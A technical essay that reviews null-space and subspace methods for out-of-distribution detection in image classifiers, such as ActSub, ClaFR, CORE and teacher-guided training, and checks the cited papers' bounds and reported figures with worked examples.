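*Don't forget the nullspace!* (Idnani, Madan and colleagues, 2023) connects a similar movement, which it calls "nullspace occupancy", to the accuracy that classifiers lose when familiar classes appear in a new setting. The paper reports nullspace occupancy on five datasets: RotatedMNIST (rotated digits), PACS and DomainNet (the same objects in several visual styles), TerraIncognita (wildlife photographs from different camera locations), and ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of ImageNet classes).

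The null space here may not be that of the final layer. Idnani and colleagues describe test data that lie in the null space of the features learned from the original domain, which suggests a subspace defined by data. Yadid and colleagues instead summarise the finding as features drifting into the null space of the final layer. For that layer, the invariance proof shows that a null component of any length can't cause a misclassification by itself, so the row component must have shrunk or turned towards the wrong class.

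As a remedy, Idnani and colleagues project intermediate representations onto the span of the directions that give the highest training accuracy. They report consistent improvements under distribution shift and say that null-space behaviour also helps explain networks trained on poisoned data. Rezaei and Sabokrou describe the remedy differently, as training the weights with orthogonal gradient descent to reduce null-space occupancy.

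Projecting the final feature onto the row space of $W$ would leave the logits unchanged, so it could not improve accuracy. Similar reasoning applies at earlier layers. If a projection raises the accuracy of an already trained network, it must have removed something that affected the network's output. The improvement would then come from suppressing directions that the network uses but that lower its accuracy in the new domain, and those directions are not null in the strict sense.

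## Should directions that the classifier barely uses count as well?

A direction can lie outside the null space and still have almost no effect on the logits. For example, a final layer might have rows $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, \varepsilon, 0)$ and no bias. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the second axis is in the null space, and the feature $(1, 4, 0)$ has a NuSA ratio of 0.24. When $\varepsilon$ is one billionth, the second axis is in the row space, and the same feature's ratio rises to 1, the maximum, even though the second logit has only risen from zero to four billionths.

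In practice, an exact boundary is therefore arbitrary. Rounding errors are often larger than a billionth, so software that finds a null space already has to treat very small values as zero. The exact definition also doesn't help with networks such as ViT-B/16 and most language models. Their final weight matrices have more rows than columns, and such matrices generally have no null space.

### Measuring how weakly W responds

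The singular value decomposition (SVD) measures the response of $W$ direction by direction:

$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad Wv_i = \sigma_i u_i$$

The columns $v_i$ of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors in feature space, and the columns $u_i$ of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors in logit space. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are nonnegative and in descending order. Moving a feature a distance $t$ along $v_i$ moves the logits a distance $\sigma_i t$. The $v_i$ with $\sigma_i = 0$ span the null space, counting $\sigma_i$ as zero for $i > C$.

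To relax the null space, we can choose a cut-off $k$ and also include the directions after $v_k$ whose singular values are small but not zero. If $\delta$ lies in this larger subspace, the energy score can change only a little:

$$|\text{energy}(h + \delta) - \text{energy}(h)| \;\le\; \|W\delta\| \;\le\; \sigma_{k+1}\|\delta\|$$

The first inequality holds because the gradient of the energy score with respect to the logits is the vector of class probabilities, whose length is at most 1.

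Even a direction with a small singular value can affect the energy score if a feature moves far enough along it. With $\sigma_{k+1} = 0.01$, a move of length 3 changes the score by at most 0.03, but a move of length 300 could change it by 3. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) uses the same inequality to bound the difference between the energy scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. One step of the proof includes terms for how far familiar and unfamiliar features extend along the weak directions, but the final bound drops the term for unfamiliar features. That term can be the larger of the two if unfamiliar features extend unusually far along those directions.

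### Two rules for the cut-off

ActSub, the method of Zöngür and colleagues, splits each feature at the cut-off into a much-used part and a little-used part:

$$h_{\text{much}} = \sum_{i \le k} (v_i \cdot h)\,v_i, \qquad h_{\text{little}} = h - h_{\text{much}}$$

They treat length as a rough measure of information and choose the $k$ that brings the two parts' average lengths over the training images as close together as possible. Suppose $W$ has singular values 3, 1, 0.1 and 0, and a typical training feature has coordinates 4, 2, 3 and 3 along the corresponding directions. With $k = 2$, the two parts have lengths 4.47 and 4.24, which are closer than with any other $k$. The little-used part therefore contains the direction with singular value 0.1 as well as the null direction.

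The published formula minimises the average of $\|h_{\text{little}}\| - \|h_{\text{much}}\|$ without an absolute value. Taken literally, it would put every direction into the much-used part, because that makes the difference as negative as possible. But the text makes clear that the aim is to balance the two lengths.

The balance depends on the features as well as on $W$. If the typical coordinates were 2, 1, 3 and 4, the best choice would be $k = 3$, and the direction with singular value 0.1 would count as much-used.

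A more serious problem arises if the null components of the training features are longer on average than their row components. The balance point then falls inside the null space, where all singular values are zero and $W$ provides no basis for ranking the directions, so which null directions end up in the much-used part depends on the software that computes the SVD. Networks with few classes may have this problem. In the better of the two ResNet-18s that Rezaei and Sabokrou measured, for example, the average angle of 27 degrees corresponds to a component in the null space of nine rows about twice as long as the rest of the feature. The problem may not matter much in practice, since ActSub did well on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC of 96.87% compared with 96.16% for SCALE.

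On ImageNet, the rule seems to give a sensible cut-off. Zöngür and colleagues varied the cut-off for a ResNet-50 and a MobileNetV2 (a small convolutional network for phones). Classification accuracy had already levelled off when the two parts had equal lengths, and moving the cut-off in either direction from there made OOD detection worse.

ClaFR, introduced by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, chooses the cut-off from $W$ alone. It keeps the strongest directions until their singular values add up to about 90% of the total. In the four-direction example it would keep two, whatever the features were. Its score is the length of the much-used part after scaling the feature to length 1, so it is the NuSA ratio with a smaller row space and no shift of origin. (The last line of the pseudocode uses the unscaled feature,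 but the score then no longer ranks inputs by reconstruction error, as the paper intends.)

On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, ClaFR averages 89.2% across five OOD datasets, compared with 86.8% for NECO, 85.0% for energy and 83.6% for ViM. These averages are recalculated from the individual dataset results because some of the printed averages are slightly off. Cut-offs between 80% and 95% of the total gave similar results. Wang, Lu and colleagues don't list NuSA among the competing methods, so their main comparison doesn't show whether leaving out the weak directions helped.

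### How ActSub uses the two parts

ActSub computes a similarity score from the little-used part of a feature. It draws a random 10% of the training images and finds the $N$ images whose little-used parts have the highest cosine similarity to that of the input. With $c$ as the average of these $N$ similarities, the score is

$$S_{\text{sim}} = -\log(1 - c)$$

The logarithm spreads out values that would otherwise lie close together. Average similarities of 0.90 and 0.99, for example, become 2.30 and 4.61.

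ActSub applies feature shaping, by default SCALE, to the much-used part and then computes an energy score. This is meant to keep the little-used part from influencing which entries the shaping method selects, the interference described earlier. Removing the little-used part can introduce negative entries, even if the encoder ends in a ReLU. For example, if the weight matrix has rows $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$, removing the null component turns the feature $(3, 0, 0)$ into $(2, -1, 1)$. Negative entries may be why SCALE does poorly on ConvNeXt, but they evidently did no great harm on the ResNet-50. The near-OOD results even kept improving as Zöngür and colleagues raised SCALE's percentile threshold, whereas SCALE on the whole feature gets worse beyond the 85th percentile.

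The final score multiplies the two. With signs chosen so that larger means more familiar,

$$S = S_{\text{sim}}^{\,\lambda} \cdot S_{\text{shaped}}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ sets the influence of the little-used part. Zöngür and colleagues use 2 for ResNet-50, 1 for ViT-B/16 and 0.5 for MobileNetV2. Doubling the similarity score therefore quadruples the final score on ResNet-50 but raises it by only 41% on MobileNetV2. They choose $\lambda$ using held-out OOD images, so someone without such images would have to guess it.

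ActSub also has to store information about the training images, but not much. On ResNet-50, replacing the 10% sample with cluster centres numbering 0.1% of the training set lowered the far-OOD AUROC from 96.96% to 96.85% and the near-OOD AUROC from 84.24% to 83.73%.

### What the little-used part contributes

On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the full method had a higher AUROC than SCALE for both near-OOD images (84.24% compared with 81.36%) and far-OOD images (96.96% compared with 96.53%). The near-OOD images came from NINCO and SSB-Hard, whose classes are similar to those of ImageNet. The far-OOD images came from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

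To find out where the gains come from, Zöngür and colleagues computed the similarity score on its own from different parts of the feature:

| Part of the feature | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Principal-subspace residual | 64.10% | 71.55% |
| Residual, with the softmax-invariant direction added | 65.68% | 90.62% |
| Exact null component | 66.43% | 92.20% |
| Little-used part | 67.51% | 92.74% |
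| Much-used part | 70.18% | 76.34% |
| Whole feature | 71.75% | 87.77% |

For far-OOD images, the little-used part of the feature works better than the whole feature by about five percentage points, so including the much-used part makes detection worse. The exact null component alone gives nearly all of this advantage, and the weak directions outside the null space add only half a point.

The order is different for near-OOD images. The whole feature does best, and every subspace that leaves out the much-used directions has an AUROC between 64% and 68%. Plain energy reaches 75.89% on the same images. A new class that resembles a familiar one probably differs from it in the kinds of detail that the classifier uses to separate its classes, so the much-used directions plausibly contain more of the evidence.

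Relaxing the null space matters more for feature shaping. With only the exact null component removed, the shaped energy score had an AUROC of 81.68% on near-OOD images and 96.35% on far-OOD images. Removing the whole little-used part raised the near-OOD AUROC to 84.90% but lowered the far-OOD AUROC to 93.58%. Adding the similarity score then raised the far-OOD AUROC to 96.96% and lowered the near-OOD AUROC by less than one point. So the near-OOD improvement comes from keeping the weak directions out of the shaping step, and the similarity score mainly makes up for the resulting loss on far-OOD images.

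The similarity score doesn't have to be limited to the little-used part of the feature to make that repair. When the score used the whole feature, the combined method had an AUROC of 84.11% on near-OOD images and 96.00% on far-OOD images. Limiting the comparison to the little-used part adds 0.13 and 0.96 points. The far-OOD gain is clearer in the FPR95, which falls from 17.98% to 14.29%.

The little-used part is much less reliable on MobileNetV2:

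| OOD dataset | Little-used part alone | Much-used part alone | ActSub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 96.42% | 92.58% | 94.95% |
| SUN (scenes) | 73.12% | 96.24% | 96.02% |
| iNaturalist | 70.43% | 97.67% | 97.43% |
| Places (scenes) | 64.83% | 93.51% | 93.08% |
| Average | 76.20% | 95.00% | 95.37% |

Plain energy averages 84.91% on these datasets, well above the similarity score. Including the little-used part raises the AUROC on Textures but slightly lowers it on the other three datasets.

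The similarity score may do poorly on MobileNetV2 partly because it compares directions. ClaFR, which measures the relative length of the part it keeps, averages 87.4% on the same four datasets with a MobileNetV2, 11 points more than the similarity score. The comparison is rough, because the cut-offs differ and plain energy averages about three points less in the ClaFR experiments than in those of Zöngür and colleagues. But the 11-point gap is much larger than this difference in the energy results.

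ViT-B/16 is a useful test of the relaxed null space because its exact null space is generally empty. SCALE works badly on this network, so Zöngür and colleagues also combined ActSub with GEN, the entropy-like score. Adding ActSub raised GEN's near-OOD AUROC from 76.30% to 78.45% and its far-OOD AUROC from 91.35% to 91.62%. Weak directions can therefore be useful even when none is strictly null, although the far-OOD gain is tiny. ViM still did better on the far-OOD images (92.84%), and a variant of the Mahalanobis distance did better on the near-OOD ones (80.09%).

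### Weak directions and low-variance directions

PCA ranks directions by how much the training features vary along them, whereas the SVD of $W$ ranks them by how much moving along them changes the logits. The two rankings can differ widely. In the ResNet-50, as in many trained networks, the softmax-invariant direction is almost exactly the singular direction with the smallest nonzero singular value. But Zöngür and colleagues found that it overlapped with many high-variance principal directions of the training features, most of all with the first.

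This combination is possible because the training loss does not stop features from varying a lot along the softmax-invariant direction. PCA then keeps the direction in its principal subspace because its variance is large, while a cut-off based on $W$ treats it as little-used.

Forcing the softmax-invariant direction into the PCA residual raised the far-OOD AUROC of the similarity score from 71.55% to 90.62%. Zöngür and colleagues take this as evidence that a detector should distinguish low variance from low effect on the output. But the exact null space doesn't contain that direction and does even better, so the score can work well without it.

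A possible explanation is that cosine similarity works only if familiar features share a component. PCA leaves out the directions in which familiar features vary most, so what remains may be mostly small, unrelated deviations, and two familiar images would then have dissimilar residuals. Suppose the residuals of two familiar images are $(0.5, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5, 0)$, and the residual of an unfamiliar image is $(0, 0, 3)$. All three are perpendicular to each other, so cosine similarity can't separate the unfamiliar image from the familiar ones. If all three also have a component of 4 along a fourth direction, the cosine is 0.98 between the familiar images and 0.79 between either of them and the unfamiliar image. The shared component turns the difference in length into a difference in angle. The softmax-invariant direction might supply such a component to the PCA residual. The null space might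 have one of its own, because under complete neural collapse all familiar features have the same null component.

This would also explain an apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues, who proposed ViM and found that the principal-subspace residual beat the NuSA ratio on BiT. They used the length of the residual, which still separates the familiar and unfamiliar images in the example. The subspaces also differed, because Zöngür and colleagues removed 512 principal directions, about half as many as Wang and colleagues, and so had a much larger residual. The ranking may depend on what the detector measures within the subspace, so the results don't establish that one kind of subspace is better in general.

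Researchers have also used variance-based subspaces to filter features, as ActSub does with $W$. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* describes one version that projects every feature onto a principal subspace shared by all classes, and another that uses a separate subspace for each class. Both versions then compute existing scores from the projected feature.

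Some results for variance-based methods are not credible. Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 100% on skin images for a score based on the PCA residual. They report an AUROC of 99.77% and an FPR95 of 42.04% for a version without their main step. These last two figures can't both be right, because if 42.04% of unfamiliar inputs score above the lowest 5% of familiar ones, the AUROC can be at most $1 - 0.4204 \times 0.05$, or 97.9%.

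### CORE removes only one direction

CORE goes much further than relaxing the null space. Yang and colleagues remove only the direction of the row $w_{\hat{y}}$ that belongs to the predicted class $\hat{y}$ and keep everything else:

$$h_{\parallel} = \frac{w_{\hat{y}} \cdot h}{\|w_{\hat{y}}\|^2}\,w_{\hat{y}}, \qquad h_{\perp} = h - h_{\parallel}$$

The classifier uses a large part of the remainder $h_{\perp}$, although they call it "everything the classifier discards". In the earlier example, the matrix with rows $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$ and the feature $(3, 2, 2)$ give the logits $(5, 4)$. The classifier predicts the first class, so $h_{\parallel} = (2.5, 0, 2.5)$ and $h_{\perp} = (0.5, 2, -0.5)$. The logits of $h_{\parallel}$ alone are $(5, 2.5)$. Adding $h_{\perp}$ raises the second logit by 1.5 and lowers the probability of the first class from 92% to 73%. Only part of the remainder,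 the null component $(1, 1, -1)$, has no effect on the logits.

For ResNet-50, the remainder has 2,047 dimensions, of which 1,048 are in the null space and 999 affect the logits of other classes. Neural collapse can reduce this "cross-talk" through the features, because it leaves familiar ones with little in the row space apart from the direction of their own class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge some cross-talk but argue that neural collapse limits it by spreading the rows of $W$ out at equal angles, which has the opposite effect. With 1,000 classes, the cosine between any two rows is about $-0.001$, so every other row lies almost entirely in the space of the remainder. The parallel part therefore has almost no influence on the other 999 logits, which depend on the remainder instead.

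The detector compares the direction of the remainder with an average for the predicted class. For each class $c$, Yang and colleagues average the remainders of some training images and scale the result to length 1, which gives $\mu_{\perp}^{(c)}$. The membership score of a new input is

$$S_{\text{mem}} = \cos\left(h_{\perp},\, \mu_{\perp}^{(\hat{y})}\right)$$

CORE then standardises the membership and energy scores, using their means and standard deviations on familiar images, and adds them. About 13 training images per class were enough on ImageNet. Using the whole training set raised the average AUROC by at most 0.8 points.

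The class averages make CORE more specific than ActSub's similarity score, which accepts a close match with any training image. Under CORE, the remainder of a picture classified as "crab" must also resemble the remainders of other crabs.

Yang and colleagues tested the two scores separately and together on five networks. The first two were trained on CIFAR-100 and the others on ImageNet. The AUROCs are averages over eight OOD datasets, and the null-space dimensions are again calculated assuming that the weight matrix has full rank.

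| Network | Null-space dimensions | Energy | Membership | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 412 | 80.3% | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| WideResNet-40-2 | 540 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,048 | 82.0% | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | none in general | 79.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| Swin-B | 24 | 84.0% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| Average | | 80.6% | 81.3% | 84.9% |

The combined score beats both of its parts on every network, so the membership score adds information that energy lacks. But the null space can't be the main source of that information. On ViT-B/16, the logits generally determine the whole feature, including the remainder, yet the membership score still beats energy by three points. Its lead over energy is largest on Swin-B, where the null space has only 24 dimensions.

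Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they computed how much higher the average membership score was for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. The difference was 0.325 on Swin-B and 0.267 on ViT-B/16, but less than 0.09 on each of the three convolutional networks, which have the large null spaces.

I am also cautious about their explanation of why the combination works. They argue that the two scores fail independently because the scores come from perpendicular parts of the feature. But Energy uses all the logits, so it also depends on the remainder, and even perpendicular parts can rise and fall together from one image to the next. The correlations measured among familiar images are better evidence. They ranged from 0.06 on Swin-B to 0.49 on the WideResNet, so the scores are nearly uncorrelated on some networks but not on all.

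A high energy score can cancel out a low membership score in the sum. For example, standardised values of 3 and $-3$ add up to 0, the average for a familiar image. The sum therefore doesn't always flag an input when either score is unusually low, although Yang and colleagues also describe it as an "OR" rule that does. A soft minimum of the two scores is closer to an OR, but it did slightly worse in their tests, with an average AUROC of 83.8%.

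CORE's gains over energy are also uneven across datasets. On ResNet-50, the AUROC rises by 17.9 points on the deliberately hard ImageNet-O and by only 0.2 points on Places. Without ImageNet-O, the average gain on this network falls from 4.7 to 2.7 points.

On OOD images that closely resemble the training classes, adding the membership score can make detection worse. With ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, CORE had an AUROC of 77.4% and energy had 79.2%. Yang and colleagues explain that the remainders of such similar images point in much the same directions as those of familiar ones. On ResNet-50, CORE had a lower AUROC than energy on SSB-Hard (67.6% against 70.3%) but a higher one on NINCO (82.5% against 79.5%). Zöngür and colleagues report 81.14% for ActSub on SSB-Hard and 72.08% for energy. The energy results from the two groups differ too little to explain ActSub's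 lead over CORE, but much of that lead comes from SCALE, which had 77.35% on its own.

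## When does the null space hold no evidence, or misleading evidence?

A detector that uses the null component works only if the feature vectors of unfamiliar inputs have some component in the null space and those of familiar inputs lie mostly outside it. $W$ guarantees neither condition, because it determines only where the null space lies. How much of a feature vector lies there depends on the encoder.

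### Networks trained on one kind of image

Most of the results so far come from networks trained on CIFAR or ImageNet, which contain many kinds of photograph. Many practical classifiers are trained on only one kind of image, such as microscope images of tissue, so all their training images share the same overall look. That look can't help tell the classes apart, and nothing in the cross-entropy loss preserves it in the feature.

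Training concentrates the features in the few directions that separate the classes and suppresses the other directions, for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. *Beyond the Class Subspace* calls this domain-sensitivity collapse. As a result, a tissue classifier might give a street scene features similar to those it gives tissue.

Weight decay acts on the encoder as well as on $W$, so the encoder may not pass on the unusual part of an image. The earlier argument about weight decay assumes that it does, so that an unfamiliar feature extends in a direction that no training feature uses, $W$ ignores that direction, and the evidence ends up in the null space. In the paper's linear example, the encoder is a matrix $A$ and the input is $x = ya + s$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the class, $a$ is a fixed direction and $s$ is variation unrelated to the class. With weight decay, the best $A$ supposedly ignores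 everything perpendicular to $a$, so a shift $\delta$ in such a direction gives $A\delta = 0$. The feature doesn't change, and the shift appears in neither the row component nor the null component.

The example needs a further assumption. Suppose $x = (y + n, n)$, where $n$ is random noise. The second entry is perpendicular to the class direction, but subtracting it from the first entry recovers $y$ exactly, so a good encoder would keep it. The conclusion holds for directions in which every training image has the value zero.

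The same five researchers had earlier attempted a more general proof. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, assume that training minimises

$$I(x; h) - \beta\, I(h; y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. They conclude that the best feature has zero mutual information with whatever identifies the kind of image. But mutual information depends on the distribution of inputs, and here that is the training distribution. Suppose some variable equals 0 on every training image, and the encoder adds 100 times that variable to one entry of the feature. The mutual information is zero, yet an image with the value 1 shifts the feature by 100. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the encoder ignores a new kind of image.

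A before-and-after comparison of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on varied images, is more convincing. The team applied the Mahalanobis distance to its features, first with the network frozen and then after fine-tuning it separately on eight datasets, each containing a single kind of image. They reverse the definition of FPR95 used so far, so here it is the share of familiar images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. I will call this the false-alarm rate. With unfamiliar images of other kinds, such as digits, textures and scenes, the rate rose from 1.09% to 22.30% after fine-tuning, which evidently made the evidence harder to use. With unfamiliar classes of the same kind as the training images, the rate fell from 81.21% to 68.30%, so fine-tuning also added some useful information.

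### A bound on the response of the logits

The paper's theory uses a "class subspace", spanned by the $k$ directions along which the training features vary most, with $k$ about $C - 1$. These directions come from PCA, not from $W$. The part of a feature outside them is a principal-subspace residual, although the paper also calls that region the null space. The bound for logit-based scores is

$$D(S_{\text{ID}}, S_{\text{OOD}}) \;\le\; \|W\|\,\varepsilon + L\,\eta\,\tau$$

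Its terms are:

- $D$, the Wasserstein distance between the familiar and unfamiliar scores, meaning the average distance the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other;
- $\|W\|$, the largest singular value of $W$;
- $\varepsilon$, the distance between familiar and unfamiliar features inside the class subspace;
- $\eta$, the most that $W$ stretches any unit vector outside the class subspace;
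- $\tau$, the root-mean-square length of familiar features outside the class subspace;
- $L$, a constant of at most 1 for the energy score and 2 for the maximum softmax probability.

The proof drops the term $\eta\,\tau_{\text{OOD}}$, where $\tau_{\text{OOD}}$ is the counterpart of $\tau$ for unfamiliar features. The paper gives no reason for dropping it.

The omission can make the bound false. Suppose $W$ has the rows $(1, 0.1)$ and $(-1, 0.1)$ and there is no bias. The familiar features are split equally between $(3, 0.1)$ and $(-3, 0.1)$, and the unfamiliar ones between $(3, 5)$ and $(-3, 5)$. The class subspace is the first axis, where the two sets coincide, so $\varepsilon = 0$. With $\eta = 0.141$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the energy scores can differ by at most 0.014 under the printed bound. The actual scores are 3.01 and 3.50, a difference of 0.49. Restoring $\tau_{\text{OOD}} = 5$ raises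 the limit to 0.72, which is above the actual difference.

If the class subspace contains the whole row space, then $\eta = 0$ and the missing term makes no difference. Unfamiliar features can then extend any distance outside the subspace without affecting the logits, as in the invariance proof, and this doesn't require collapse. Collapse matters for detectors that use the whole feature, because it could leave no signal for them to detect outside the class subspace. The paper gives a similar bound for nearest-neighbour distances, and that proof also drops $\tau_{\text{OOD}}$. For the Mahalanobis distance, the paper does state the necessary condition that unfamiliar features must have a small component outside the class subspace too.

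### Evidence that survives collapse

To test the theory, the team trained a ResNet-50 on five class splits of each dataset. They measured collapse by the effective rank of the features, which equals $r$ when $r$ directions share the variance equally. In six datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes, although the features have 2,048 dimensions. The other two datasets, Rock and Garbage, had much higher effective ranks because their images vary a lot within each class.

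The paper also compares the average energy of familiar and unfamiliar features outside the class subspace. The unfamiliar average was higher in 28 of the 30 splits of the six strongly collapsed datasets and in all 10 splits of the other two. The paper counts this as a successful prediction, but the result fits poorly with the claim that training suppresses these directions for both kinds of input.

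The two findings are compatible if unfamiliar features have components outside the class subspace that are small, but large relative to those of familiar features. Suppose familiar features have a spread of 1 inside the subspace and 0.01 outside it, while an unfamiliar feature reaches 0.05 outside it. This deviation adds little to the Euclidean distance. The Mahalanobis distance divides each squared deviation by the familiar variance, which gives $0.05^2/0.01^2 = 25$. Software often adds a small constant to each variance for numerical stability, and a constant of 0.01 would reduce this contribution to about 0.25. A detector's sensitivity to such features therefore depends on how it weights the directions.

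The false-alarm rates for unfamiliar images of other kinds support this reading:

| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Energy | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue (kidney microscopy) | 5 | 5.3 | 79.2% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Colon (tissue samples) | 6 | 5.2 | 70.7% | 13.3% | 12.7% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 62.9% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 7 | 8.1 | 50.1% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
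| Yoga (poses) | 4 | 4.5 | 34.1% | 33.9% | 30.2% |
| Fashion (clothing) | 7 | 6.2 | 15.8% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| Rock | 5 | 307.9 | 70.6% | 60.4% | 46.5% |
| Garbage | 6 | 79.0 | 35.0% | 31.8% | 14.5% |

Tissue is the clearest case. Collapse is severe there and energy is nearly useless, but the Mahalanobis distance detects 95% of the unfamiliar images while rejecting fewer than 4% of the familiar ones, so the feature must still contain strong evidence. That evidence probably lies outside the class subspace, because energy mostly misses it. The Mahalanobis distance can't confirm this by itself, since it uses the whole feature.

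The amount of collapse also doesn't reliably predict how badly a detector will do. Rock is the least collapsed dataset, yet the Mahalanobis distance has its second-highest false-alarm rate there. This may be because Rock has only about 1,245 training images, too few to estimate a reliable covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions.

### Teacher-guided training

The paper's remedy gives the encoder a second task that requires information about the kind of image. A frozen DINOv2 network serves as the teacher and turns each training image into a feature $u$. The method subtracts the average teacher feature $\mu$ and projects out the directions that separate the teacher's class means:

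$$u_{\text{dom}} = (I - P_{\text{cls}})(u - \mu)$$

A small auxiliary network $g$ must then predict the direction of $u_{\text{dom}}$ from the classifier's own feature $h$. The total loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\left(g(h),\, u_{\text{dom}}\right)\right]$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy and $\lambda = 1$ in the main experiments. Unlike cross-entropy, the new term can act directly on null directions, because $g$ takes the whole feature as its input. After training, the user discards the teacher and $g$, and the classifier runs at its usual cost.

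According to the printed averages for ResNet-50, the false-alarm rate on other kinds of image fell by 10.8 percentage points for ViM, 11.6 for the Mahalanobis distance and 12.3 for nearest neighbours. (The abstract gives 12.9 for nearest neighbours, which doesn't match the table.) Averaging the results for individual datasets gives a smaller fall for the Mahalanobis distance, from 22.5% to 15.6%, or 6.9 points.

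The gains are uneven. The Mahalanobis distance improved from 12.7% to 0.7% on Colon but got slightly worse on Garbage and Yoga, although the paper states that distance-based scores benefit uniformly. The energy score improved on average but worsened from 15.8% to 53.7% on Fashion. When the network being trained was also a DINOv2, the average for the Mahalanobis distance barely changed, from 22.30% to 21.46%. The paper attributes this to the teacher having the same architecture and pretraining, so that it adds little new information.

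New classes of the same kind of image remain hard to detect. Even after teacher-guided training, ViM had a false-alarm rate of 60.7% on them. Using the teacher's features alone doesn't solve the problem either. On Colon, those features separate other kinds of image from familiar ones almost perfectly, but catching 95% of unfamiliar tissue types with them means rejecting every familiar image.

Yang, Kar and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler remedy that keeps the two sources of evidence separate. It first rejects any image whose DINOv2 feature is too far from those of the training images, then passes the rest to an ordinary detector on the trained classifier. This leaves the classifier unchanged, but DINOv2 must run on every new image.

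### Rare classes that spread into the null space

Familiar inputs can cause trouble too, especially when some classes have very few training images. Peng and colleagues measure how much the features of a class vary in directions that the logits ignore. For class $c$, with $n_c$ training images and mean feature $\mu_c$, the classifier-null scatter is

$$A_c^{\text{null}} = \frac{1}{n_c - 1} \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} \left\|P_{\text{null}}(h_i - \mu_c)\right\|^2$$

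On long-tailed CIFAR, where some classes have few training examples, the rare classes often have more of this scatter than the common ones. Any detector that treats a long null component as a sign of unfamiliarity may therefore mistake inputs from rare classes for out-of-distribution inputs.

Suppose again that $W$ selects the first two of three entries. Three images of a common class have third entries of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and three images of a rare class have 0, 1.5 and 3. The scatter is 0.25 for the common class and 2.25 for the rare one. A detector that rejects images with null lengths above 2 rejects one of the rare images and none of the common ones. The usual 95% threshold can hide such errors, because a detector could reject every image of a class that makes up 1% of the familiar test set and still accept 95% of the whole set.

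Some of the extra scatter may come only from longer features. In several of the networks, features of rare classes were between 1.13 and 1.49 times as long as those of common classes. Multiplying every feature by 1.49 multiplies the scatter by 2.2 but leaves the null share unchanged, so a ratio such as NuSA should be less affected than null length. Peng and colleagues didn't test a detector based on the null component alone, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

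Their own detector uses the whole feature. It scales every feature to length 1, then computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, using one covariance matrix pooled over all classes. The table compares it with other scores on networks trained without auxiliary outliers, using cross-entropy and a correction for class frequency. Only the first two scores do not depend on the null component.

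| Score | AUROC, long-tailed CIFAR-10 | AUROC, long-tailed CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 85.06% | 73.44% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 81.32% | 67.96% |
| Mahalanobis, one covariance per class | 46.49% | 50.40% |
| Mahalanobis, pooled covariance | 45.39% | 54.81% |
| Scaled features, one covariance per class | 77.65% | 71.95% |
| Scaled features, pooled covariance | 85.67% | 78.35% |

On CIFAR-10, energy is only 0.6 points behind the best score and easily outperforms the three other versions of the Mahalanobis distance. Access to the null component therefore doesn't help a detector that weights it badly. A covariance matrix estimated from a class's $n$ training images has rank at most $n - 1$, so a rare class leaves most directions without a useful estimate. Energy can also perform best, as it did on the PATT network mentioned earlier.

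Energy does worse on CIFAR-100, where the pooled detector, which uses the whole feature, beat it by 1.9 to 17.1 points on all seven networks trained without auxiliary outliers. The size of the null space doesn't explain this. Going from 10 classes to 100 removes up to 90 dimensions from the same encoder's null space, yet the pooled detector gained on Energy for six of the seven training methods.

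Another explanation is that the rows of $W$ for rare classes can collapse together. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* notes this and suggests, without testing it, that logit-based scores should then deteriorate first. When two rows become identical, the rank of $W$ falls by one if they were previously independent of each other and of the other rows. A direction that used to separate two rare classes then joins the null space, so the null component would contain information about familiar classes as well as unfamiliar ones.

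### Evidence lost before the final layer

If the encoder gives an unfamiliar image exactly the same feature as a familiar one, both components of the feature and the logits are also the same, so no score computed from them can separate the two images. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls this feature collapse and describes a partial test for it. Identical features have identical distances to the class centres, and therefore identical density estimates, so if the density estimates of familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, there is no feature collapse. Overlap doesn't prove that there is collapse, because two different features can be equally far from a class centre.

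Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that classifiers aren't trained to learn what distinguishes their classes from everything else. They trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and used dogs as the OOD inputs. A network can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs. The final layer had three classes and 512 features, so its null space had at least 509 dimensions, but the Mahalanobis distance still had an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely above chance.

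A detector can fail even when the features contain the evidence it needs, so Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar features, using labelled examples of both. They treat the gap between its AUROC and a perfect score as "irreducible error", which no detector based on those features can avoid. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes, this error was still above 5% even for the largest DINOv2 model.

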